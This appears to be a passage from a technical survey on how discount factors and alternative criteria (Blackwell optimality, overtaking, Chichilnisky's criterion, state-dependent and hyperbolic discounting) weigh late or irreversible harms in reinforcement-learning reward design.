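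The estimate also depends on what the agent does later. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 but starts a leak, which will cause a harm of 5 after 1,000 steps unless the agent patches it at step 500, which reduces its reward by 0.5. If the designer applies a penalty of 5 when the agent takes the shortcut, the agent will refuse a shortcut that is worth taking. If it takes the shortcut anyway, it has no reason to patch the leak, because patching won't remove the penalty. It is better to apply no penalty at first and a penalty of 5 at step 500 if the agent doesn't patch the leak. In general, the penalty for an action should equal the harm that even the best later behavior cannot prevent. To calculate that harm, the designer has to solve the long-term planning problem before writing the reward.

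Permanent harms are harder to handle without discounting, because a harm of h per step that lasts forever has no finite total to use as a penalty. The designer has to decide how long the harm will last or stop counting it at some point, and either choice reintroduces a kind of discounting.

### Letting penalties grow

The other repair is to multiply the penalty at step t by γ⁻ᵗ. The discount cancels this factor, so a harm of size H lowers total discounted utility by H whenever it occurs.

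For the reward to stay Markov, the state has to include a clock, because the penalty for the same damage now depends on the day. This turns an environment with a few states into one with infinitely many. The rewards are also unbounded. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 23,200 at step 1,000 and about 4 × 10⁴³ at step 10,000. The usual proof that the Bellman equation has a unique solution relies on bounded rewards, so it no longer applies, and the designer loses much of the convenience that made discounting attractive. If the harm is permanent, the growing penalties add up to infinity, so a permanent faint smell gets the same score as a permanently poisoned river.

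The clock has a less obvious problem. If only the penalties grow, the agent becomes more cautious as time passes, even when the shortcut itself hasn't changed. At step 0, it takes the shortcut if H is below 1. At step 1,000, the shortcut's benefit has shrunk by a factor of 23,200 but its harm hasn't shrunk, so a harm of 0.00005 is enough to deter the agent.

The designer could instead offset the discounting that occurs after the act, by setting the penalty for a harm d steps later to H divided by γᵈ. When the agent considers a new shortcut, the harm then counts as H however long the delay, but the agent gives it too much weight once it is on its way. With γ = 0.99, H = 2 and a delay of 1,000 steps, an agent 100 steps from the harm would give up nearly 17,000 in immediate reward to prevent it.

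If the benefits grow at the same rate as the penalties, both problems disappear, but γ also cancels out. This leaves an undiscounted sum, which brings back the infinite totals that discounting was meant to avoid.

### Discount factors close to 1

Choosing a γ very close to 1 might keep discounting from doing damage. David Blackwell looked for a policy that is optimal for *every* discount factor close enough to 1. In the shortcut example, 1 − γᵈH approaches 1 − H as γ approaches 1, so such a policy avoids the shortcut whenever H exceeds 1, at any delay. It also avoids the shortcut if the harm is permanent, however small h is, because γᵈh/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

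*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) summarizes the proof that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations whose solution gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so the values cross only finitely many times unless they are equal at every γ. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies that choose by state alone, so there is a last crossing at some γ below 1, and the ranking of these policies doesn't change between that γ and 1.

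The *Blackwell discount factor* is the value of γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. For a one-off harm in the shortcut example, it is the γ at which γᵈH = 1. If H is 2, this is about 0.9993 for a delay of 1,000 steps and 0.99993 for a delay of 10,000. It is always below 1 but approaches 1 as the delay grows, so no single γ works in every environment.

Raising γ doesn't always make an agent more careful. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 now or choose a plan that gives 6 after one step and −8 after two. The plan is worth 6γ − 8γ², which equals 1 at γ = 1/4 and at γ = 1/2. Below 1/4, the agent is too impatient to choose the plan. Between 1/4 and 1/2, it values the 6 enough, and discounts the later harm enough, to choose the plan. Above 1/2, it takes the 1 again. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the best action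 can flip any number of times, at any discount factors we choose. A designer who sees the same behavior at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 therefore can't conclude that it will stay the same at other values of γ.

How close to 1 does γ have to be? Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, answer in terms of the number of states n, the largest reward W, and a number M such that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. The rewards have to be whole numbers. They prove that a discount factor of 1/(1 + ρ) is always close enough if ρ is below

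1 / (4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C)

where C is the middle binomial coefficient of n + 1, or 70 when n is 7.

They also construct a hard case for an agent that minimizes costs. Restated for an agent that maximizes rewards, it involves a shortcut that the agent can take repeatedly. With seven states and M = 10, the agent can either wait, which earns 0, or take the shortcut, which earns 1. Each use of the shortcut has a one-in-ten chance of starting a chain of accidents. At every link, the chain has a one-in-ten chance of continuing, and otherwise the agent returns to the start. If six of these one-in-ten events happen in a row, the agent enters a state where it loses 1 per step forever. A single use therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to that state, but an agent that keeps using the shortcut will eventually reach it.

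The discounted agent stops using this shortcut only when γ exceeds about 0.999999. If each link has a chance of one in a hundred instead of one in ten, γ has to exceed 0.999999999999. For the one-in-ten case, the bound above guarantees that a ρ below one in 280 million is enough. This bound is much tighter than Grand-Clément and Petrik's earlier one, which requires γ to be within about 10⁻²⁷⁴ of 1 for the same seven states.

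The difficulty can arise even without chance, since Allamigeon and colleagues also construct deterministic environments in which the required γ approaches 1 so quickly that 1/(1 − γ) grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Values of γ near 1 slow computation, because the number of steps that standard algorithms need grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

A designer with a finite list of environments can still choose one γ for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses γ as a training setting, points out that a finite set of problems has a largest Blackwell discount factor, and that this factor is below 1. An infinite set may have no largest factor. For example, the set of all shortcuts with a one-off harm of 2, one for each possible delay, has none.

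### Counting every step equally

If every γ below 1 is too small in some case, we could compare streams of rewards without discounting. The best-known criterion for this is *average reward*, the limit of the average over the first T steps as T grows.

Average reward gives no weight to temporary harms, so the agent is indifferent between the shortcut and the long way round even if H is a billion. But a permanent harm lowers the average by h no matter when it starts, so no finite number of finite benefits can outweigh it.

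Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average can jump when a policy changes only slightly. Suppose one policy never risks a permanent harm, and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it at each step. The second policy is certain to cause the harm eventually, so its average is lower by the full h, as if it had caused the harm on the first day. Someone who expects to run a machine for ten years would not see a one-in-a-billion risk at each step as equally bad as a harm on the first day.

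*Overtaking* corrects the neglect of one-off harms by comparing running totals. One stream is at least as good as another if, for any positive margin, however small, its total eventually never falls behind by more than that margin. The shortcut's total is 1 ahead until the harm arrives and 1 − H ahead afterwards, so the agent avoids the shortcut if H exceeds 1. A permanent harm of 0.001 per step cancels the shortcut's benefit about 1,000 steps after the harm begins, and the long way round is ahead from then on.

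Bowling and colleagues' rule for comparing policies is nearly the same when γ is 1, but two running totals may keep overtaking each other.

Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an example of this, restated here with floods. A dam causes a flood of size 2 every second year, starting in year 2. Its owner can pay 1 in year 1 to move the floods to years 3, 5, 7 and so on. The running totals are 0, −2, −2, −4, −4 without the payment and −1, −1, −3, −3, −5 with it. Each is ahead every other year, so neither overtakes the other. The same happens for any payment between 0 and 2.

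*Average overtaking* settles such cases by averaging the difference between the running totals. Here the difference alternates between 1 and −1, so its average is 0 and the owner should be indifferent. If the payment is below 1, the owner should pay. This seems right, since the floods cost 1 per year on average and the payment delays them all by a year. In finite MDPs, average overtaking is equivalent to comparing discounted sums in the limit as γ approaches 1. Blackwell optimality is slightly stricter because it also breaks ties. For instance, it favors the shortcut when H is exactly 1.

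Jonsson shows that a designer who wants to treat all times alike has little choice in how to rank streams of rewards. He requires that an improvement at any step makes a stream better, that swapping the rewards of two steps leaves a stream equally good, and that Koopmans's stationarity holds. He also requires that adding the same rewards to two streams doesn't change their order, and that one stream is at least as good as another if it is better whenever both are cut off late enough. Under any ranking that meets these five conditions, a policy that is optimal among those that choose by state alone is also optimal for average overtaking.

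Under this rule, any risk of permanent harm, however small, outweighs every one-off benefit. If the shortcut causes a permanent harm with probability q, it lowers the expected average by qh. An agent following this rule would refuse to cure a disease today if the cure had a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving a faint smell forever. This preference violates the continuity axiom, and most people who object to discounting late harms probably don't want to go this far.

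### A separate weight for the long run

A discounted sum gives a late permanent harm almost no weight, while an undiscounted sum gives it unlimited weight. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed something in between in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), starting from two axioms. The first rules out a dictatorship of the present, in which, whenever one utility stream is better than another, changes far enough in the future can never reverse the order. The second rules out a dictatorship of the future, in which changes within any finite initial period can never reverse it.

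Discounted sums give what Chichilnisky calls a dictatorship of the present, because the bound 2Rγᵈ/(1 − γ) shows that changes after a late enough step are too small to reverse a strict preference. Average reward gives a dictatorship of the future, and her two axioms rule out both kinds. She finds that overtaking also fails her axioms, but proves that some preferences satisfy both.

The criterion usually associated with her adds a term for the long run. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) gives it in continuous time, and in steps it is

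(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + α · (the reward in the long run)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights in the discounted part add up to 1, so setting α to 1 gives the long-run reward as much weight as the rewards at all time steps combined. The long-run reward is the limit of rₜ. In an MDP where rewards cycle forever, their average is the natural replacement for this limit.

In the shortcut example, a one-off harm leaves the long-run term at 0, so with γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the harm needed to deter the agent is still 23,200. A permanent harm of h per step has a total weight of (γᵈ + α)h, against a benefit of 1 − γ. With α = 1, an h of 0.01 is enough to deter the agent, compared with 232 under plain discounting. This threshold stays near 0.01 even if the delay is a million steps. The weight on permanent harm is finite, so an agent that uses this criterion can still accept a tiny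 risk of a permanent harm for a large enough gain. A designer could set α by deciding how large a permanent harm would just cancel a benefit today.

In a later paper, *Avoiding extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) argues that maximizing this kind of utility is equivalent to maximizing discounted utility under a constraint on long-run survival. This helps explain α, which acts as the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint.

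When the agent can repair the damage, the criterion can lead it to postpone the repair forever. Suppose the reward is −0.6 per step while the damage lasts, −100 on the step when the agent repairs it, and 0 afterwards, with γ = 0.99 and α = 1. Repairing now scores −0.01 × 100 = −1. Never repairing is worse, at −1.2, made up of −0.6 for the dated rewards and −0.6 for the long run. But repairing one step later scores −(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 1) = −0.996, which is slightly better than repairing now, because the delay makes no difference to the long run. At the next step the agent faces the same choice and postpones the repair again. If it keeps reasoning this way, it never repairs the damage, even though it ranks that outcome lowest.

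No optimal plan exists in this example, because repairing later is always better than repairing sooner, but never repairing is worst. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* connects this difficulty to time inconsistency. The criterion is the limit of a sum of two discounted terms, one with the ordinary rate and one whose rate shrinks to zero. For every positive value of the second rate, the agent's later preferences conflict with its earlier plan.

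### Why no score treats all times equally

The table shows how large a harm must be to deter an agent from a shortcut with a reward of 1, if the harm is certain to occur after 1,000 steps. Entries that depend on γ use γ = 0.99.

| Criterion | One-off harm H | Permanent harm h per step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Above 23,200 | Above 232 |
| Harm charged in advance | Above 1 | No finite total to charge |
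| Penalties that grow with a clock | Above 1 | Any, with an infinite total |
| Blackwell optimality | Above 1 | Any |
| Average reward | Never deters | Any |
| Overtaking and average overtaking | Above 1 | Any |
| Chichilnisky's criterion, α = 1 | Above 23,200 | Above 0.01 |

No row both gives full weight to a late one-off harm and keeps the total weight of a permanent harm finite, because the two are incompatible when harms add up. If harms count fully at every date, even a permanent harm as slight as the faint smell over the valley eventually outweighs any finite benefit.

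The trouble may come from adding, and some other kind of score might treat all times equally. Economists have studied whether one can, with generations in place of steps. They call equal treatment *anonymity*, meaning that swapping the rewards of two dates leaves the score unchanged. Anonymity alone is easy to satisfy. As *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) points out, giving every stream the same score would do, though such a score is useless. We also need *strong Pareto*, the condition that a stream scores higher if it is better at one or more dates and worse at none. Without it, a score might overlook a harm altogether.

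Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous score satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) specifies that continuity here treats two streams as close if their rewards are close at every date. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score, continuous or not, satisfies both conditions for all infinite streams.

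The proof needs only streams in which each day is either clean or harmed:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let A(x) be the stream that is clean on day n if qₙ is below x and harmed otherwise.
2. Let B(x) be A(x) with one harmed day made clean. By strong Pareto, B(x) scores higher than A(x), so there is a gap between their scores.
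3. Take any y above x. A(y) is clean on every day that A(x) is, and on infinitely many others. By anonymity, we can move B(x)'s extra clean day to one of those others without changing its score. A(y) is now clean on all of B(x)'s clean days and on more besides, so A(y) scores higher than B(x).
4. The gap for x therefore lies entirely below the gap for y. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and every gap contains a fraction that lies in no other gap. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score can exist.

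Weakening strong Pareto helps only if we weaken it a lot. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* reports a 2009 result that no anonymous score exists even if the score only has to rise when rewards improve at infinitely many dates. We would ask at least this of a score meant to reflect permanent harms. An anonymous score can satisfy *weak Pareto*, which requires a higher score only when every date is better. For example, if rewards take finitely many values, we can score a stream by its worst reward. This gives a late disaster the same weight as an early one, but once one disaster has happened, further disasters just as bad don't lower the score.

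Each criterion in the table avoids this result by dropping a requirement. Discounting and Chichilnisky's criterion violate anonymity, average reward violates strong Pareto, and overtaking does not assign a single number to each stream. Overtaking also leaves some pairs of streams unranked, which is hard to avoid. Jonsson cites Luc Lauwers's proof that no explicit rule can satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto and also rank every pair of streams of 0s and 1s.

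These results matter less for a designer who knows the environment. They concern all possible streams, but a finite MDP produces only a few of them if the agent's policy depends only on the state. Jonsson notes that average overtaking ranks every pair of these streams. When γ is above the last crossing, a discounted sum also ranks the deterministic streams in the same order, apart from ties. So in a known finite environment, some γ below 1 treats late harms almost as the advocates of equal treatment want. The same γ may be too small in an environment with longer delays or rarer accidents.

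## Can one discount factor rank plans with moves that cannot be undone?

A constant discount factor γ can give a late harm too little weight. It also restricts how an agent compares taking an irreversible step now, taking it later and never taking it. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which no γ below 1 can represent the agent's preferences.

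### Three paths along a cliff

A walker follows the side of a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. At each step the walker can stay on the same path or jump down one level, but can never climb back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that end on the low path:

| Plan | Utility |
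|---|---|
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down at once, then again | 70 |
| Start on the high path, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 |

Can a discounted sum reproduce all seven utilities? If the state records only which path the walker is on, there are five possible moves and therefore five rewards to choose. The utility of a plan has to equal the reward r for its first move plus γ times the utility of the rest, which gives:

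- *Stay low*: 100 = r + 100γ, so r = 100 − 100γ.
- *Jump from middle to low*: 80 = r + 100γ, so r = 80 − 100γ.
- *Jump from high to middle*: 70 = r + 80γ, so r = 70 − 80γ.
- *Stay on the middle path*: 70 = r + 80γ, so r = 70 − 80γ.
- *Stay high*: 60 = r + 70γ, so r = 60 − 70γ.

This fixes all five rewards, but two plans still need scores. At γ = 0.9, staying high earns −3 per step, for a discounted total of −30, and staying on the middle path earns −2 per step, for a total of −20. The correct scores are 50 and 0, so both totals are wrong and their order is reversed. Changing γ doesn't help, because each step on the middle path earns 10(1 − γ) more than a step on the high path, and over an infinite walk that difference always adds up to exactly 10.

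### Now, later or never

The example fails because of the utility lost by waiting. Waiting one step before jumping lowers utility by 10 on both paths. Never jumping lowers it by 80 on the middle path (from 80 to 0) but by only 20 on the high path (from 70 to 50).

With a constant factor, the penalty for each step of waiting is γ times the one before. Never jumping therefore has a total penalty of 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + …, or 10/(1 − γ), on both paths. A total of 80 requires γ = 0.875, and a total of 20 requires γ = 0.5.

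The jump in this example is not a harm, because the low path is the best of the three. The example concerns one-way moves in general, but the same argument applies to harms if we reverse the sign of every utility, which makes the jump a harm. Preventing an irreversible harm permanently is then always worth 1/(1 − γ) times as much as postponing it by one step. At γ = 0.99, this ratio is 100 for every harm the agent could postpone by waiting in an unchanging state.

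A designer may not want to value a year's delay at the same fraction of full prevention for every harm. A town might value keeping its swimming lake for one more year at a twentieth of keeping it for good. It might value postponing a frog species' extinction by a year at only a thousandth of preventing it, because it mostly cares whether the species survives at all. Neither judgement seems irrational, but the first needs a yearly γ of 0.95 and the second needs 0.999.

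The calculation would be the same if the walker could climb back, since none of the seven plans involves doing so. But an agent that can undo a step can usually try it and see what happens, so the choice between taking it now, later or never matters most when the step is irreversible.

### A factor for each move

Pitis argues that the cliff utilities are rational by deriving a more flexible score from seven axioms. The axioms concern *prospects*, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy. He avoids ranking histories because a history includes only the chance outcomes that occurred. If an agent risked an accident and escaped, its history doesn't show how it would have behaved after the accident. He also assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on what happened earlier.

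The first four axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are:

- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions*: two policies are equally good from a state if they lead to exactly the same random process from there.
- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent ranks policies for its later steps in the same order just before and just after it takes its next action.
- *Horizon continuity*: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

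It follows that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E(U(s′, Π))

where R is a reward and Γ is a positive factor that can differ between states and actions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh later obtained the same form for histories, with only one axiom beyond the standard four. A constant γ below 1 satisfies all seven of Pitis's axioms, but the axioms do not require one.

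The table compares the rewards that γ = 0.9 requires with one choice of R and Γ that Pitis gives for the cliff.

| Move | Reward if γ = 0.9 | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Stay high | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying on the middle path is worth 0. Waiting one step gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 on the high path and 0.875 × 80 = 70 on the middle path, as required. The factors for staying on these two paths, 0.5 and 0.875, are the ones implied by the loss in value from waiting. Other values would also work for the other three moves.

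A constant factor of γ = 0.9 is good enough if the designer cares only about the order of the seven plans. Raising the reward for staying high from −3 to 2 puts all seven in the right order, although it still gets gambles between them wrong. But the order also fails once we add an eighth plan, waiting two steps on the middle path before jumping, which is worth 0.875 × 70 = 61.25.

Jumping from the high path at once and waiting one step on the middle path are each worth 70. With an extra step of waiting at the start, the high-path plan is worth 60 and the middle-path plan 61.25. Under a constant discount factor, the two original plans still contribute equally after the extra step, so that step must earn a higher reward on the middle path. Staying on the middle path forever would then be worth more than staying on the high path forever, which contradicts the original utilities.

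Adding the product of the discount factors so far to the state avoids the problem. Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by this product before giving it to the agent. A walker who stays high then receives 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, which sum to 50 without further discounting. The state has to include the product for these rewards to be Markov. The cliff example therefore rules out a constant factor when the state records only the path, but not for every possible description of the walk.

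### Factors above 1

Nothing in the recursion keeps Γ below 1. Only horizon continuity limits it, by requiring that the distant future eventually stops mattering.

Epstein used nearly the same recursion but ruled out such factors with an argument that relies on repeating the same move. Pitis replies that some moves can't be repeated, and that a chess program doesn't need to value a game in which it plays the same opening pawn move forever.

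He gives a version of the cliff in which a walker who tries to stay high slips to the middle path half the time and then jumps to the low path. With a factor of 1.2 for trying to stay high, the utility X satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

so X = 182.5. The weight on the future grows by a fifth at each step, but the chance of still being on the high path halves, and 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 is below 1.

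The permitted discount factors therefore depend on the environment. If someone installs a handrail and the walker slips only one time in ten, the product becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 and the utility is infinite. A designer who chooses a factor above 1 for a dangerous place may thus get infinite utilities when the place becomes safer. Bowling and colleagues define preferences without reference to the environment and keep the factor between 0 and 1.

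Economists also use discount factors above 1. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets the factor be any non-negative function of the state, the action and the next state. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes work by Stachurski and Zhang in which the factor only has to be below 1 on average in the long run.

### Getting only the best policy right

A designer who wants to keep a constant γ has a partial way out. Pitis proves that, if an optimal policy exists, some reward makes it optimal under any γ below 1. Write U\*(s) for the utility of behaving optimally from state s, and U\*(s, a) for the utility of taking action a first and behaving optimally afterwards. The reward is

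R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E(U\*(s′))

He calls the resulting model the *optimizing MDP*. For the cliff, its rewards are those in the γ = 0.9 column above. It correctly ranks jumping as the walker's best choice, and it also correctly scores any single mistake followed by perfect behavior. This is better than giving a reward of 0 for the right action and −1 for any other, which penalizes all mistakes equally.

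However, the designer has to solve the whole planning problem to find U\* before writing the reward. The reward also depends on the transition probabilities, so it will usually be wrong in a different environment.

The more dangerous problem is that agents are rarely optimal. Suppose training never discovers the jump from the middle path to the low one. A walker on the high path then compares staying there, which scores −30, with jumping to the middle path and staying there, which scores −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. It jumps and can never return. Under Pitis's values of R and Γ, this lowers its utility from 50 to −2.

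Pitis derives a formula for the gap between a policy's score and its true utility. For a policy that stays in one state, it reduces to

utility = score − [(Γ − γ)/(1 − Γ)] × (best score − score)

At γ = 0.9, staying high scores 100 less than the best policy from there, and so does staying on the middle path. The formula then adds 80 to the first score but only 20 to the second, which gives the correct 50 and 0. The same shortfall in score can therefore correspond to very different losses in utility.

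When Γ is above γ, the score is too high instead. At γ = 0.8, for example, staying on the middle path scores 30, although it is worth 0. A designer who wants the future to count for more just before an irreversible harm faces this problem, because a lower constant γ will overrate imperfect policies there.

### What the factor means near an irreversible step

Before an irreversible harm occurs, 1 − Γ is the value to the agent of postponing it by one step, as a share of the value of preventing it for good. A designer can try to estimate this share, but the estimate has to be precise. Pitis points out that the discount factor depends on how long a step is, and that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%.

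Engineers mostly use varying factors to mark where a task ends. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the factor for each transition lie anywhere from 0 to 1, where 0 cuts off everything that follows. This can go wrong, as in her example of a simulated taxi that loses about 1 per step until it delivers its passenger. If the factor is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi collects the passenger, then repeatedly drives away and comes back. It loses only 2.6 by returning before the zero factor cuts off all later losses, and it would lose more by completing the trip. When White instead applies a factor of 0.1 to the pickup action, the taxi takes the best route to the destination.

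A low discount factor at an irreversible harm creates the same incentive. If a disaster has a penalty of 10 and a discount factor of 0, an agent that would otherwise face ongoing penalties totaling 50 will prefer the disaster.

Some methods for training robots avoid this by making sure the agent has future reward to lose. In *CaT* (2024), a legged robot that breaks a limit risks losing all future reward, and the risk grows with the size of the violation. The robot keeps moving, but the learning algorithm treats its later rewards as if they might not arrive. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) applies the method to robots for work on the Moon. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* assumes that rewards are never negative, and multiplies both the current reward and γ by a survival probability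 that falls with each violation. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, it matched the most realistic gait from a specialized method and reached its own best result after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the specialized method.

These methods seem useful for keeping a robot within its operating limits, but they represent harm to others poorly because the penalty is a share of the agent's own future reward. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 per step expects a discounted total of about 100, so a 10% chance of losing everything lowers that total by about 10. For a robot that earns 0.1 per step, the same damage lowers the total by only about 1. The problem is worse when the damage is permanent. If it brings a 10% chance of loss at every later step, the first robot's expected total falls to about 8, and a further violation of the same size lowers it by less than 1. The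 agent therefore has little reason to avoid further irreversible harm after the first.

An agent can also learn the discount factor from experience. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. Training the network only to reduce prediction errors fails, because it can do so by discounting future rewards more heavily, so the method trains it to match rewards collected over several steps. In a simulated navigation task with hazards, the average safety cost was 29 with the learned factor and 53 with a fixed one, but the spreads were 19 and 41, so this is weak evidence.

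Wang and colleagues treat the discount factor mainly as an aid to learning, and it tends to be smaller where the next step predicts little about longer-term results. That might well be the case just before a rare accident, when a designer would want the future to count most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often treats the factor as a tuning parameter rather than a claim about preferences, despite Pitis's axioms. An improvement in training is therefore not evidence that the factor weighs harms correctly.

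Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found a limit to his earlier recursion. When an agent adds up several goals with different discount factors, the total can't satisfy the recursion, because its factor for a move would have to equal every goal's factor. The agent can still plan consistently, but only if its preferences depend on the past, a possibility his 2019 assumptions excluded. Adding one number per goal to the state is enough to track the relevant past. A designer who wants to discount harms more slowly than benefits needs this kind of memory, even if every move has its own factor.

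## Do hyperbolic discounting or separate rates for harms do better?

A constant discount factor shrinks late harms quickly. To give them more weight, a designer might use a curve that falls more slowly or discount harms at a lower rate than rewards. But either change can make an agent abandon its plans when the time comes to carry them out, unless its discounting depends on the date or on what has happened so far.

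### Curves that flatten out

*Hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a faster fall at the start. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. Each further step of delay removes a smaller share of the remaining weight. With k = 1, the first step removes half, but the tenth removes only 9%.

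*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* gives successive time steps the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β and δ are both below 1. The factor β lowers the weight of every step after the present one. After that first drop, each weight is δ times the one before.

The table shows how large a harm must be to deter an agent from a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 now, if the harm comes after 1,000 steps. The first three curves all discount by about 1% at the first step, so the differences between them come from later steps.

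| Weight at delay t | One-off harm | Permanent harm per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | Above 23,200 | Above 232 |
| 1/(1 + 0.01t) | Above 11 | Any |
| 1/(1 + 0.005t)² | Above 36 | Above 0.03 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.999 | Above 5.4 | Above 0.0054 |

Hyperbolic discounting does much better on late one-off harms. With k = 0.01, a penalty of a million deters the agent at delays of up to about 100 million steps, compared with fewer than 1,375 under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. A bounded penalty still fails if the delay is long enough, but few designers need to worry about delays that long.

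Hyperbolic discounting has a problem with permanent harms because its weights, 1/(1 + kt), add up to infinity. Any permanent harm, even a faint smell over a valley, then outweighs any finite benefit, just as it does without discounting. The total grows slowly, though. With k = 0.01, the weights of the first million steps add up to about 920, and making the period ten times as long adds only about 230. Fedus and colleagues avoid infinite totals by assuming that every episode ends, but the weight of a permanent harm then depends on how long the designer makes the episodes.

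Another solution is to raise 1 + kt to a power above 1, as in the third row. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, suggest this because it makes the total finite while keeping most of the hyperbola's shape. A late permanent harm then has a large but finite weight, which many designers probably want.

### Refusing from a distance, accepting on arrival

Suppose that k = 1 and that a shortcut pays 1 and causes a one-off harm of 3 five steps later. When the agent is 20 steps away from the shortcut, the benefit has a weight of 1/21 and the harm a weight of 1/26. Taking the shortcut scores

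1/21 − 3/26 = −0.068

so the agent plans to refuse it. On arrival, the same shortcut scores 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, and the agent takes it. The preference flips between two steps away and one step away, although the agent has learned nothing new. Economists call this a *preference reversal*.

With a constant factor, the harm's weight is always γ⁵ times the benefit's, so the agent never changes its mind. Under the hyperbola, when the benefit is n steps away, the harm's weight is (1 + n)/(6 + n) times the benefit's. That ratio is nearly 1 when the benefit is far off but only 1/6 when it is immediate. Whenever the benefit comes before the harm, the reversal therefore makes the agent more harmful than it planned to be. The same happens when the agent must give up reward now to prevent a later harm, because it plans to give up the reward and then doesn't.

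Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the preference reversal happens only at the last step, when the agent can take the shortcut. Before then, β discounts the shortcut's benefit and harm equally. At that step, the benefit is immediate, so β discounts only the harm.

Permanent harms have the same problem if their discounted total is finite. Suppose the weights are 1/(1 + t)², and the shortcut gives an immediate benefit of 1 but causes a harm of 1 at every step from the fifth onwards. From 20 steps away, the discounted harm is about 17 times the discounted benefit, so the agent plans to avoid the shortcut. On arrival, the harm is only 0.18 times the benefit, so the agent takes it. If the harm is also irreversible, the agent can't repair it when it next reconsiders.

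### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

The economist Robert Strotz analysed these reversals in 1955. He showed that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes them. With any other curve, the agent's behaviour depends on how it deals with its own later preferences. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three possibilities:

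- A *naive* agent makes the best plan according to its current weights, takes one step, and then plans again from scratch. It ignores the fact that it may not follow through.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and picks the best action given that prediction.
- A *committed* agent, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, makes one plan at the start and keeps to it.

In their example, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With k = 1, joining and exercising scores −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile at the start. After joining, however, exercising scores −16 + 30/2 = −1. The naive agent joins and then goes home, which scores −1. The sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins, which scores 0. The committed agent joins and exercises, which scores 1.

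In the shortcut example, the naive agent plans to refuse and then takes the shortcut. The sophisticated agent knows from the start that it will take the shortcut, but this knowledge is useless unless it can bind itself. From 20 steps away, it would give up as much as 0.068 in immediate reward to have the gate to the shortcut locked. On arrival, it would give up as much as 0.5 to have the gate unlocked, so the lock works only if the agent can't get it reopened.

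Sophistication also doesn't always determine a single policy. Skalse and Abate show that an environment can have two sophisticated policies with different values, and that choosing between them at random in each state may not be sophisticated.

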